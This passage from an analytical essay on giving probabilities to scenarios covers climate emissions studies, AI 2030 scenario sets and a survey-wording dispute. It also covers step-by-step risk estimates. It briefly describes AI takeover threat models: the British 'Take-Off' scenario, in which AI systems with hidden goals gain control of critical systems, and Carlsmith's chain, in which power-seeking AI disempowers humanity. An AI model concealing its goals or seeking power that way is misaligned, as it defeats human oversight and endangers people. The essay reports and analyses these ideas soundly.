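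Rebonato and colleagues also applied their method to seven scenarios from the consultancy Oxford Economics. They looked for weights that would make the scenarios' average output, emissions and temperature, and the links between these variables, match those in their own model. The "Climate Catastrophe" scenario received 57.5%, "Climate Distress" 35% and the baseline 5%, leaving less than 3% for the other four.

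In "Climate Catastrophe", annual emissions rise by 36% between 2025 and 2050, whereas the highest current-policy estimate in Venmans and Carr's review is a rise of 21% from 2019. Rebonato and colleagues explain that the set contains no scenario with moderate cuts, so the slowest scenarios receive much of the probability that would have gone to moderate ones. The 57.5% is therefore the weight needed to produce the right averages, not the chance of such a large rise in emissions.

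### Intervals and degrees of possibility

Some researchers doubt that an expert's knowledge always fits a single probability distribution. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* raises this question about the standard surveys, although it grants that experts can allow for known flaws in climate models. Minh Ha-Duong, a French researcher, has proposed imprecise probability and possibility theory as alternatives for long-term scenarios.

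Imprecise probability gives an interval for the probability of each outcome, while maximum entropy selects a single value from that interval. In the example with a mean of 2.7°C, the probability of 4°C lies between 0 and 0.35, that of 3°C between 0 and 0.70, and that of 2°C between 0.30 and 0.65. Salo and colleagues also reported intervals in their bounds on nuclear risk.

An interval also changes how a person bets. De Finetti's forecaster had one price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket. A forecaster with an interval from 0 to 0.35 would pay nothing for a ticket that pays a dollar if warming reaches 4°C, would sell one only for 35 cents or more, and would decline to bet at prices in between. She can still make some decisions with it. If a sea wall is worth building only when the probability of 4°C is above 40%, she can reject it, but if the threshold is 10%, she needs more information.

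Possibility theory gives each future a degree from 0 to 1, and at least one future must have a degree of 1. Ha-Duong reads the degree as an upper limit on the probability. Suppose medium emissions have a degree of 1, low emissions 0.5 and high emissions 0.2. High emissions then have a probability between 0 and 20%. The degree for "low or high" is the larger of the two, 0.5, not their sum, so medium emissions must have a probability of at least 50%.

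A scenario writer could use such a degree to show how unlikely an "implausible" scenario is without claiming to know its exact probability. But someone still has to choose the 0.2, and experts may disagree about an upper limit as much as about a probability.

### How far the results agree

The five numerical studies can be compared on a high-emission future, although they measure it in different ways:

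| Study | Climate policy | SSP5-8.5 or similar emissions | Chance of more than 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mild at best | No expert's median was above 115 billion tonnes in 2100 | Not estimated |
| Srikrishnan and colleagues | Present policies continue | Well outside the model's distributions | Not estimated |
| Huard and colleagues | Depends on the model | Unlikely after 2050 | Not given |
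| Venmans and Carr | May become stronger or weaker | 1 to 2% | 13 to 26% |
| Rebonato and colleagues | Stays far weaker than economists advise | Low but not negligible | 35 to 40% |

All five consider SSP5-8.5 unlikely or far from the central outcome, which fits the decision to leave its emissions out of the CMIP7 scenarios. They agree much less about moderately high warming. Rebonato and colleagues put the probability of warming above 3°C at about twice Venmans and Carr's central figure of 17%. The gap is wider for warming below 2°C, which Venmans and Carr give a 39% chance and Rebonato and colleagues consider very unlikely.

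Most of this disagreement is about what governments will do. Venmans and Carr expect policy to become stronger and treat the pledges as a serious guide, while Rebonato and colleagues expect the long-standing gap between advice and action to continue. A small part comes from timing, because Venmans and Carr average temperatures over 2081 to 2100, while Rebonato and colleagues look at 2100, when most high-emission futures would be warmer.

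Experts' and models' projections also differ when neither assumes strong policy. Ho and colleagues compared their 66 experts with six economic models from a 2018 study by Kenneth Gillingham and others. The models' median for 2100 was 87 billion tonnes of CO₂, compared with the experts' 58 billion, and one model's median was higher than any expert's. Ho and colleagues suggest that experts in a small field may have come to think alike. They also point out that the models sampled population growth and economic growth independently. If fast population growth tends to go with slow income growth, independent sampling will combine high values of both too often and produce too many runs with extreme emissions.

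Survey results also depend on when the survey was done. In 2015, Robert Pindyck asked 534 climate researchers how fast emissions would grow without further policy. Their answers averaged 2.3% a year, which would triple emissions in 50 years, close to RCP8.5. Six years later, RFF's ten experts gave a median close to SSP2-4.5. Their estimate was lower partly because RFF asked them to allow for future policy, but renewables had also become much cheaper by then.

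The agreement about SSP5-8.5 is weaker evidence than it would be if the five studies were independent. Srikrishnan and colleagues fitted their model using the judgments of Ho's experts, many of whom had helped to develop or apply the SSPs. One of Ho's co-authors, Detlef van Vuuren, later led the design of the CMIP7 scenarios. Srikrishnan's and Rebonato's models are both based on DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. If DICE or the experts' shared picture of the energy system omits a way for coal to recover, several of these studies will all underestimate the probability of high emissions, and averaging their results will not correct the error.

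## Scenarios for AI in 2030, with and without probabilities

Most of the probabilities for emissions scenarios came from researchers outside the teams that wrote the scenarios. For AI, scenario writers and forecasters have worked on the same question at the same time. Between November 2025 and June 2026, three organisations published descriptions of what AI might be able to do in 2030. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, and the British government's science office called their scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked a panel for percentages, but its wording left unclear what the percentages meant.

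### Four rates of progress from the OECD

The OECD scenarios come from Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper that does not represent the organisation's official views. They differ in how fast AI improves:

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What they need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | A range of tasks that take a person hours, but not reliably | Detailed prompts, context and checking |
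| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Clear assignments, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month | General directions and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive tasks as well as people or better, including revising their own strategic goals | Collaboration where necessary |

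The team reviewed the research literature, consulted AI experts and used standard foresight methods such as horizon scanning, a broad search for early signs of change. They also extended existing trends to 2030 to make the scenarios more concrete. One trend comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. At a 50% success rate, that length had doubled about every seven months. Each scenario has scores from 1 to 5 on abilities ranging from language to robotics. Each also has two variants. In one variant of "progress continues", for example, AI remains confined to digital work.

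Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. They concluded that the evidence up to October 2025 was not strong enough to discount any of the four scenarios. The experts they consulted agreed, and had little confidence in their ability to predict progress to 2030. Because Hobbs and colleagues judged only whether each scenario was plausible, a finance ministry can't tell from the paper whether acceleration is about as likely as a slowdown or a tenth as likely.

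Hobbs and colleagues wrote the scenarios to give governments a common starting point for thinking about policy, and the OECD notes that the paper also contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government can check whether its plans would work in each scenario before anyone has estimated how likely that scenario is. The scenarios could still be given probabilities, since they lie along a single scale from no progress to dramatic progress and would form a partition if the boundaries between them were clear.

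### Five stories from the British government

*AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) presents scenarios that cover society as well as technology. The office developed its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five "critical uncertainties", very important factors whose outcomes were still uncertain, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

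For the 2026 set, the office kept the method and rewrote the scenarios. It now uses six uncertainties: AI's capabilities, access to the best systems, security, adoption, the loss of jobs, and cooperation between countries. The five new scenarios follow three trajectories:

| AI's abilities by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Organisations limit what AI may do, few jobs disappear and the economy gains little |
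| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open Frontier | Freely available models nearly catch up with the best ones, which helps both businesses and criminals |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People still oversee most work, new jobs appear and the economy booms |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Transformation Economy | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
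| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Countries race and neglect safety, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control over critical systems |

The method starts out like that of the French nuclear study, but the French group ranked its combinations by probability. The British experts voted for variety, so they could leave out a likely combination because it resembled another one.

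The office considers estimates of likelihood "outside the scope" of its work. It also warns that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the future will contain elements of each and may pass from one to another. Their probabilities would therefore not have to add up to 1. The three trajectories are easier to separate, since AI that outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks cannot also outperform experts at virtually all of them. As with the IPCC's scenarios, if the five scenarios were weighted equally, each trajectory's probability would only reflect how many scenarios the office wrote about it.

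Take-Off is also much more specific than the trajectory it belongs to. It requires an arms race, an American lead and AI systems that conceal their goals, so it must be less likely than take-off in general. The set contains no scenario in which AI advances this fast and remains safe, so a reader could easily conclude that very rapid progress implies a loss of control. The office notes that more positive futures are possible with the right government action.

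Some judgments about likelihood remain in the text. The office states that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030. Even its lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026, so progress stalls in none of the five scenarios. Four months earlier, Hobbs and colleagues had found a stall plausible. The difference may be due to results from early 2026, which the British scenarios take into account and the OECD team did not have. But a department that uses only the British scenarios will not test its plans against a stall.

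The office goes too far in arguing that uncertainty of this kind, unlike risk, can't be resolved by gathering data or calculating probabilities. It replaced its 2023 scenarios because AI had improved dramatically since then, so data had changed its view of which futures were worth considering.

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so officials can test different policies against them. A department planning a retraining scheme, for instance, could compare how it would perform in Slow Burn, where only a few kinds of worker need it, and in Transformation Economy, where a large share of office workers do. The office also recommends the scenarios for contingency planning and challenging accepted views.

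### Kahn, Shell and the case against probabilities

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reviews the history and arguments of the tradition to which both sets belong. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn described different sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war, to show the US Air Force how many outcomes were possible. He presented them as hypothetical and saw no need for probabilities. In the 1960s, two corporate planners asked him whether scenarios might work in business. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric later wrote four futures for the American consumer market and assigned them intuitive probabilities. Pierre Wack's team at Shell wrote two futures for the oil industry without probabilities. Both teams described end results, whereas Kahn had described paths.

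Wack thought that managers relied too heavily on financial and statistical forecasts, and he didn't want his scenarios to look like another forecast. His approach prevailed. Wilson stopped using probabilities after joining the research institute SRI International. Peter Schwartz learned the method at SRI and Shell, co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network in 1988, and wrote *The Art of the Long View*, which became the standard book for scenario planners.

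Millett lists four arguments that these planners made:

- Scenarios should prepare managers for many futures. A "most likely" scenario draws attention away from the others, although the least likely one may bring the greatest threat or opportunity.
- Probabilities suggest more precision than anyone has, and they distract managers from the story and its implications.
- Forecasts follow trends and miss sudden breaks, which imagination can supply.
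- A team can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agrees on its probability, so asking for one undermines the shared commitment that helps a company carry out its plans.

The first argument often comes with the advice to treat all scenarios as equally likely, which, taken literally, assigns them equal probabilities. The advice makes more sense as a rule for dividing attention, so that a company plans for each scenario whatever its odds. The argument about trends is an objection to extrapolation rather than to probabilities, because a forecaster can also give a probability to a sudden break. Millett's last argument is probably true of many teams, but avoiding the question does not settle a team's disagreement about the odds, which may return when the team decides how much to spend on each plan.

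Millett replies that people don't treat scenarios equally even when told to. In his experience, teams and executives come to favour the scenarios they find "most interesting", which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Asking for probabilities forces them to look at likely futures they would rather ignore and to explain their reasoning, which others can then criticise. A minister reading the British scenarios could just as easily settle on Augmented Growth because it is the pleasant one.

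Millett's evidence comes from more than 100 projects, most of which used the analytical method behind Battelle's BASICS program. He helped develop later versions of the program and used the method at his own company, so he had a stake in the dispute. Still, users of the IPCC's scenarios also supplied weights that the scenario writers had withheld. He thinks probabilities suit only organisations that have the time and money for the analysis, a team that understands them, and managers who trust numbers more than stories.

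### RAND's advice on planning for AI

RAND, where Kahn wrote his first scenarios, has given similar advice about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the paper, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

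They found that forecasters have too few past predictions of this kind to check their calibration, and that experts looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They therefore advise governments to spend less effort debating exact probabilities and to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those that nobody has prepared for. Defence planners already do this when they prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they consider it unlikely.

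Sarma and colleagues also note that an official learns little from a forecast of 20% about whether a particular policy would change the figure. They want forecasters to add more useful probabilities that are conditional on policy, such as estimates of how soon a given kind of AI would arrive under one investment policy compared with another.

A planner can't tell from Sarma and colleagues' three criteria where to stop adding scenarios. Many AI futures would be consequential and demanding, so the planner has to sort them mostly by whether they are "plausible", which has no number attached. The advice is most useful when one set of preparations serves several futures, which Sarma and colleagues suggest is often the case when planning for hard scenarios. It is less useful when two scenarios need different and expensive preparations.

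They also bring likelihood back in by describing events that they think should prompt a government to revise its plans. Two examples are an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They argue that either one should make planners revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI is still far away.

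### The panel and its three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, asked for numbers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and answers a new set of questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. Philip Tetlock, who had run the scenario exercises on Canada and Japan, was a co-author. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

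One question in the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three names in a later survey and summarised them as follows:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
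| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI condenses years of research into months or days |
| Robots | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | Robots can assist in any home or factory |

The definitions concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as human professionals and costs no more than they do. Progress might be rapid in software and slow in robotics, so respondents had to judge which scenario fitted best overall.

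The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues reported averages because each person's three answers added up to 100%, and averages keep that total while medians may not. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, and contrasted this with company leaders who expected AI to match or surpass people between 2026 and 2029. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the 23% as the odds the experts gave to rapid progress.

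### A share of the panel or a probability

The survey asked what percentage of the panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that such a forecast does not reveal the probability of a scenario such as rapid progress. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

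Two panelists could both answer 23% for rapid progress but mean different things. The first is certain that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The second sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, which gives an expected share of 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%. The 23% is the probability of rapid progress only for the second panelist.

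The general relation is simple if progress is either rapid or not. Let p be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway if progress is not. The share to expect is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

and solving for the probability gives p = (s − b) / (a − b). The same answer of 23% can then conceal very different beliefs:

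| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The survey did not ask panelists for a and b, so nobody can calculate a probability from their answers. This would be easy only in a case like Bouchard's example of a volcano. If the question is what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again, the true share will be close to either 0% or 100%, so the average expectation equals the probability of an eruption. Judgments about whether AI progress was "moderate" or "rapid" will be less unanimous.

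The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal works through a case in which a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance and the panel is fallible. The best answer is not 23% under either of two scoring rules. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, which titotal understands to be the institute's rule, the best answer is the expected share. With the table's shares of 90% and 20%, that is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, the best answer is 20%, because the lower share is more probable.

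Probably few respondents made this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what respondents were supposed to estimate. According to titotal, a superforecaster named David Mathers admitted that he had misread it. A footnote in the report described yet another question, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. Many people probably gave their own probability of each scenario, in which case the published average mixes probabilities with predicted shares in unknown proportions.

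### The institute's response

One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard on the forum where the criticism appeared and at first defended calling the results probabilities. Nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid", so the institute chose to have the panel judge this later, which allows it to reward accurate forecasts. The author agreed that the report should have said "best matching", because a future that fits the rapid scenario better than the other two may still fall well short of it.

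After further discussion with titotal, the institute changed the report in early December. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the rapid scenario fits best. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the corrected wording for both the rapid and the slow figure in a summary later that month.

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and one of the report's authors, gave titotal a further reason for asking experts to predict the panel's answers. If a stubborn expert called Bob will describe progress as rapid whatever happens, asking him what his colleagues will say gets around his private definition of "rapid". But his answer combines his view of AI with his view of his colleagues. Someone who expects AI to advance rapidly and someone who expects the panel to answer at random could give the same figure.

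Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. He seems to be right about this, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report stands. The question still mattered more than most of the other 17, few of which dealt with AI progress in general. To fix it, titotal suggested asking experts first for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The first answer gives the expert's own opinion, and the other two can be scored.

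Karger and colleagues' survey on the economy, published in March 2026, asked respondents for their own probabilities. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. The LEAP experts' predicted share for slow progress had been 28%. The two surveys had different respondents, so the gap doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

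Respondents to the new survey forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario. Economists expected annual growth of 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues used these forecasts and the scenario probabilities to separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects. They found that experts differ mainly over how highly capable AI would affect the economy. More accurate probabilities for the three scenarios would therefore resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement about growth.

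### How slow the slow scenario was

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow scenario, AI can book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent, write a song that listeners would judge equal to a major label's, and do any well-defined office task that takes a competent assistant up to an hour. Household robots make coffee. Bouchard considered this close to human-level AI and wanted the lowest scenario to be one in which progress more or less stops. In a comment on the post by titotal, Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities arriving by the end of 2030 at less than 1 in 1,000.

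The report's author answered that anyone who expected even less progress should choose "slow" as the best match. With that rule, the three scenarios cover every possibility. But putting these abilities at the bottom of the list may lead respondents to think they are the least anyone should expect. The studies of fault trees and partition dependence also suggest that a separate class for a stall would have received a noticeable share of the answers. The institute published no version with such a class, so the size of the effect is unknown.

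Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Murphy and colleagues had summarised that scenario as a plateau close to current levels, which is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's reading. The institute had tried a version of the question that covered current capabilities, but the author pointed out that longer surveys introduce their own errors. As a result, some of the variation in the answers reflects disagreement about what AI can already do.

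### The 2026 update and AI in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel again in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave no new split between slow, moderate and rapid progress, but it repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists rated this on the journalist Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

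The update also included a question about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that does nearly all non-physical work better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that it exists before 2100 and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Like the earlier question, this one relies on the panel's later opinion, but it avoids the earlier one's problem because forecasters give the probability of a single event, a majority agreeing.

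AI nearly reached one of the shorter-term forecasts while the survey was still open. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

By late 2026, AI had met the software part of the slow scenario on the available measurements. That scenario requires AI to handle half of all day-long freelance jobs, which is similar to a 50% success rate on tasks of about eight hours. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026. The match is approximate because freelance work is messier than METR's tasks. The moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all five-day jobs, which is far beyond the 80% result from May. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above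 16 hours, so it can't show how close the newest systems have come.

AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the harder fourth tier saturated in September 2026.

Robots are much further behind. Even in the British Slow Burn scenario for 2030, they do only repetitive work in controlled places such as factories. Bouchard noted in December 2025 that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. By 2030, AI could therefore exceed the moderate scenario in software and mathematics and still fall short of the slow one in household work. Panelists' votes would then depend on how much weight they give each field, as well as on what AI can do.

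"Slow" also means something different in the government scenarios than in the surveys. LEAP's slow scenario, written in 2025, has AI handling half of all day-long freelance software jobs in 2030. In Slow Burn, written a year later, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at software engineering. An official who used LEAP's 28% as the probability of Slow Burn would be applying it to a future with much more capable AI than the panel had in mind.

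## AI estimates built by multiplying steps

The LEAP experts judged whole scenarios, but a forecaster can also break one outcome into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these chances. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this with six steps and estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems will seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used ten steps and estimated a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043. Critics argue that the method gives low numbers for almost any question.

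### Six steps to a catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Such a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Each probability in the table assumes that all earlier steps have happened.

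| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total | Carlsmith's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | Many tasks seem to need planning, but groups of specialised systems might do them instead |
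| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Developers do not directly control a trained system's goals, but testing should reveal many problems |
| Damage: deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Some developers will be careless, but smaller accidents may prompt action first |
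| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Very likely, though he had not thought about it much |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every step, such as one caused by a system somebody built out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

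In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps. Even certainty about feasibility and incentives would raise the total only to 9.9%, so he must have become more worried about at least one of the later steps, or about routes outside the chain.

He gives several reasons not to put too much weight on the numbers. The whole story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

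### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI. The judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. They defined AGI as AI that people can quickly train to do nearly all valuable tasks for about the cost of a human worker or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and set the cost limit at $25 an hour.

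| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
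| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The 16% for running costs lowers the total the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that 2023 computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years, so software would have to do the brain's work with about a thousandth of the computation the brain uses. They consider this possible because evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't have, but early versions of a technology are often inefficient.

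"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" cites self-driving cars as one reason for doubt about how fast AI will learn. It lists 31 forecasts of when such cars would arrive, the oldest from 1940, and grades 27 of them as too optimistic. The other four had not yet come due. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing 44 million games in nine hours, but a car has to gather its experience on real roads. Many jobs also have to be learned in the real world.

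### How sensitive the totals are

Raising or lowering every step by ten percentage points, with a limit of 100%, changes both totals a great deal:

| Estimate | Every step ten points lower | As published | Every step ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2070 | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Transformative AGI by 2043 | 0.03% | 0.40% | 2.3% |

Few people could justify choosing 40% rather than 50% for a step such as alignment difficulty, yet moving every step down or up by ten points produces an eightfold range in the six-step estimate and a seventyfold range in the ten-step one. The shift affects the least likely steps most, because adding ten points raises a 16% step by more than half but a 90% step by only a ninth. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

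The steps in the two chains also have similar probabilities on average. The geometric mean, the probability each step would need for equal steps to give the same total, is 61% for Carlsmith and 58% for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Ten steps at 61% would give 0.7%, so most of the difference between the 5% and 0.4% totals comes from the number of steps. Having more steps isn't necessarily a flaw, since cheap AI that can do nearly everything may need ten things to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask readers to judge whether the steps are fair.

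### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, named the typical mistake in such estimates the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out the standard example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages would have made it 25%.

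Silver knew that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages, but it is hard to imagine how much one would learn from those successes. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a candidate has a hidden strength that lets him pass any stage with 90% probability, and that otherwise he passes each with 30% probability. His chance of passing the first stage is 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 30% = 50%. A forecaster who uses 50% for all six stages gets a 1.6% chance that he passes them all. But each success makes the hidden strength more likely, so the correct probabilities are 50, 66, 79, 86, 89 and 90%, and their product is 18%, about eleven times the forecaster's figure.

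Forecasters can also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates before the party convention, so he never had to pass the last of Silver's stages, a fight at the convention. How much this mattered is debatable. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) discusses another wording of the argument, in which missed routes play no critical role in Silver's forecast.

People's reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes both errors worse. To get the market's 75%, a forecaster would have had to give the last two stages something like 80% and 90%, which might have sounded overconfident. If every step gets a middling probability, a sceptic can make any outcome look improbable by adding more steps.

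The multiplication rule is correct, and the mistakes lie in the numbers that people put into it, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that nobody should use the method. Judging an outcome directly is also risky, because people easily give a detailed story a higher probability than its parts allow, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. Carlsmith similarly warns that a short argument or a direct forecast can hide how many things have to happen.

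### How well the ten-step chain answers the objection

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny both errors. They accept that ruling out a technology means ruling out every way of building it, including ways nobody has imagined. They compare building it to crossing a foggy forest, where a single clear path is enough. So they kept the steps general and made only one firm technical assumption, that transformative AGI by 2043 will run on ordinary semiconductor chips.

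In conditioning each step on the earlier ones, they raised the figures for chip production and cheaper hardware because a world close to AGI would invest far more in both. They lowered the figures for avoiding regulation and war. If computers could think and talk and were becoming cheaper every year, governments would be more likely to regulate them, and a rival power that expected to lose its standing would be more likely to start a war. Later steps therefore don't have to become more likely, as they do in the example of the hidden strength, because a technology that frightens people may meet more resistance the closer it comes.

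This is a good answer for regulation and war, but it is less complete for the technical steps. An AI that already had the right algorithms and learned faster than people do could help design chips, robots and factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this help, but they expect little of it for hardware costs because chip designers face known physical limits on energy efficiency. Much of their low total therefore depends on a claim about semiconductor physics, which specialists can examine separately.

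### Carlsmith's exchange with Soares

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4%, so Soares suspected that the number of steps had produced it.

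Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a three-step version. It gives a 65% chance that the systems are feasible, 35% that safe ones are much harder to build, and 20% that unsafe ones then cause a catastrophe, for a product of 4.6%. This version requires fewer things to happen than the six-step one, so its probability should be at least as high, but it is slightly lower than the six-step figure of 5.1%. The inconsistency is tiny compared with the uncertainty he admits to. However, the closeness of the two results is weak evidence for either, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and made the two versions agree.

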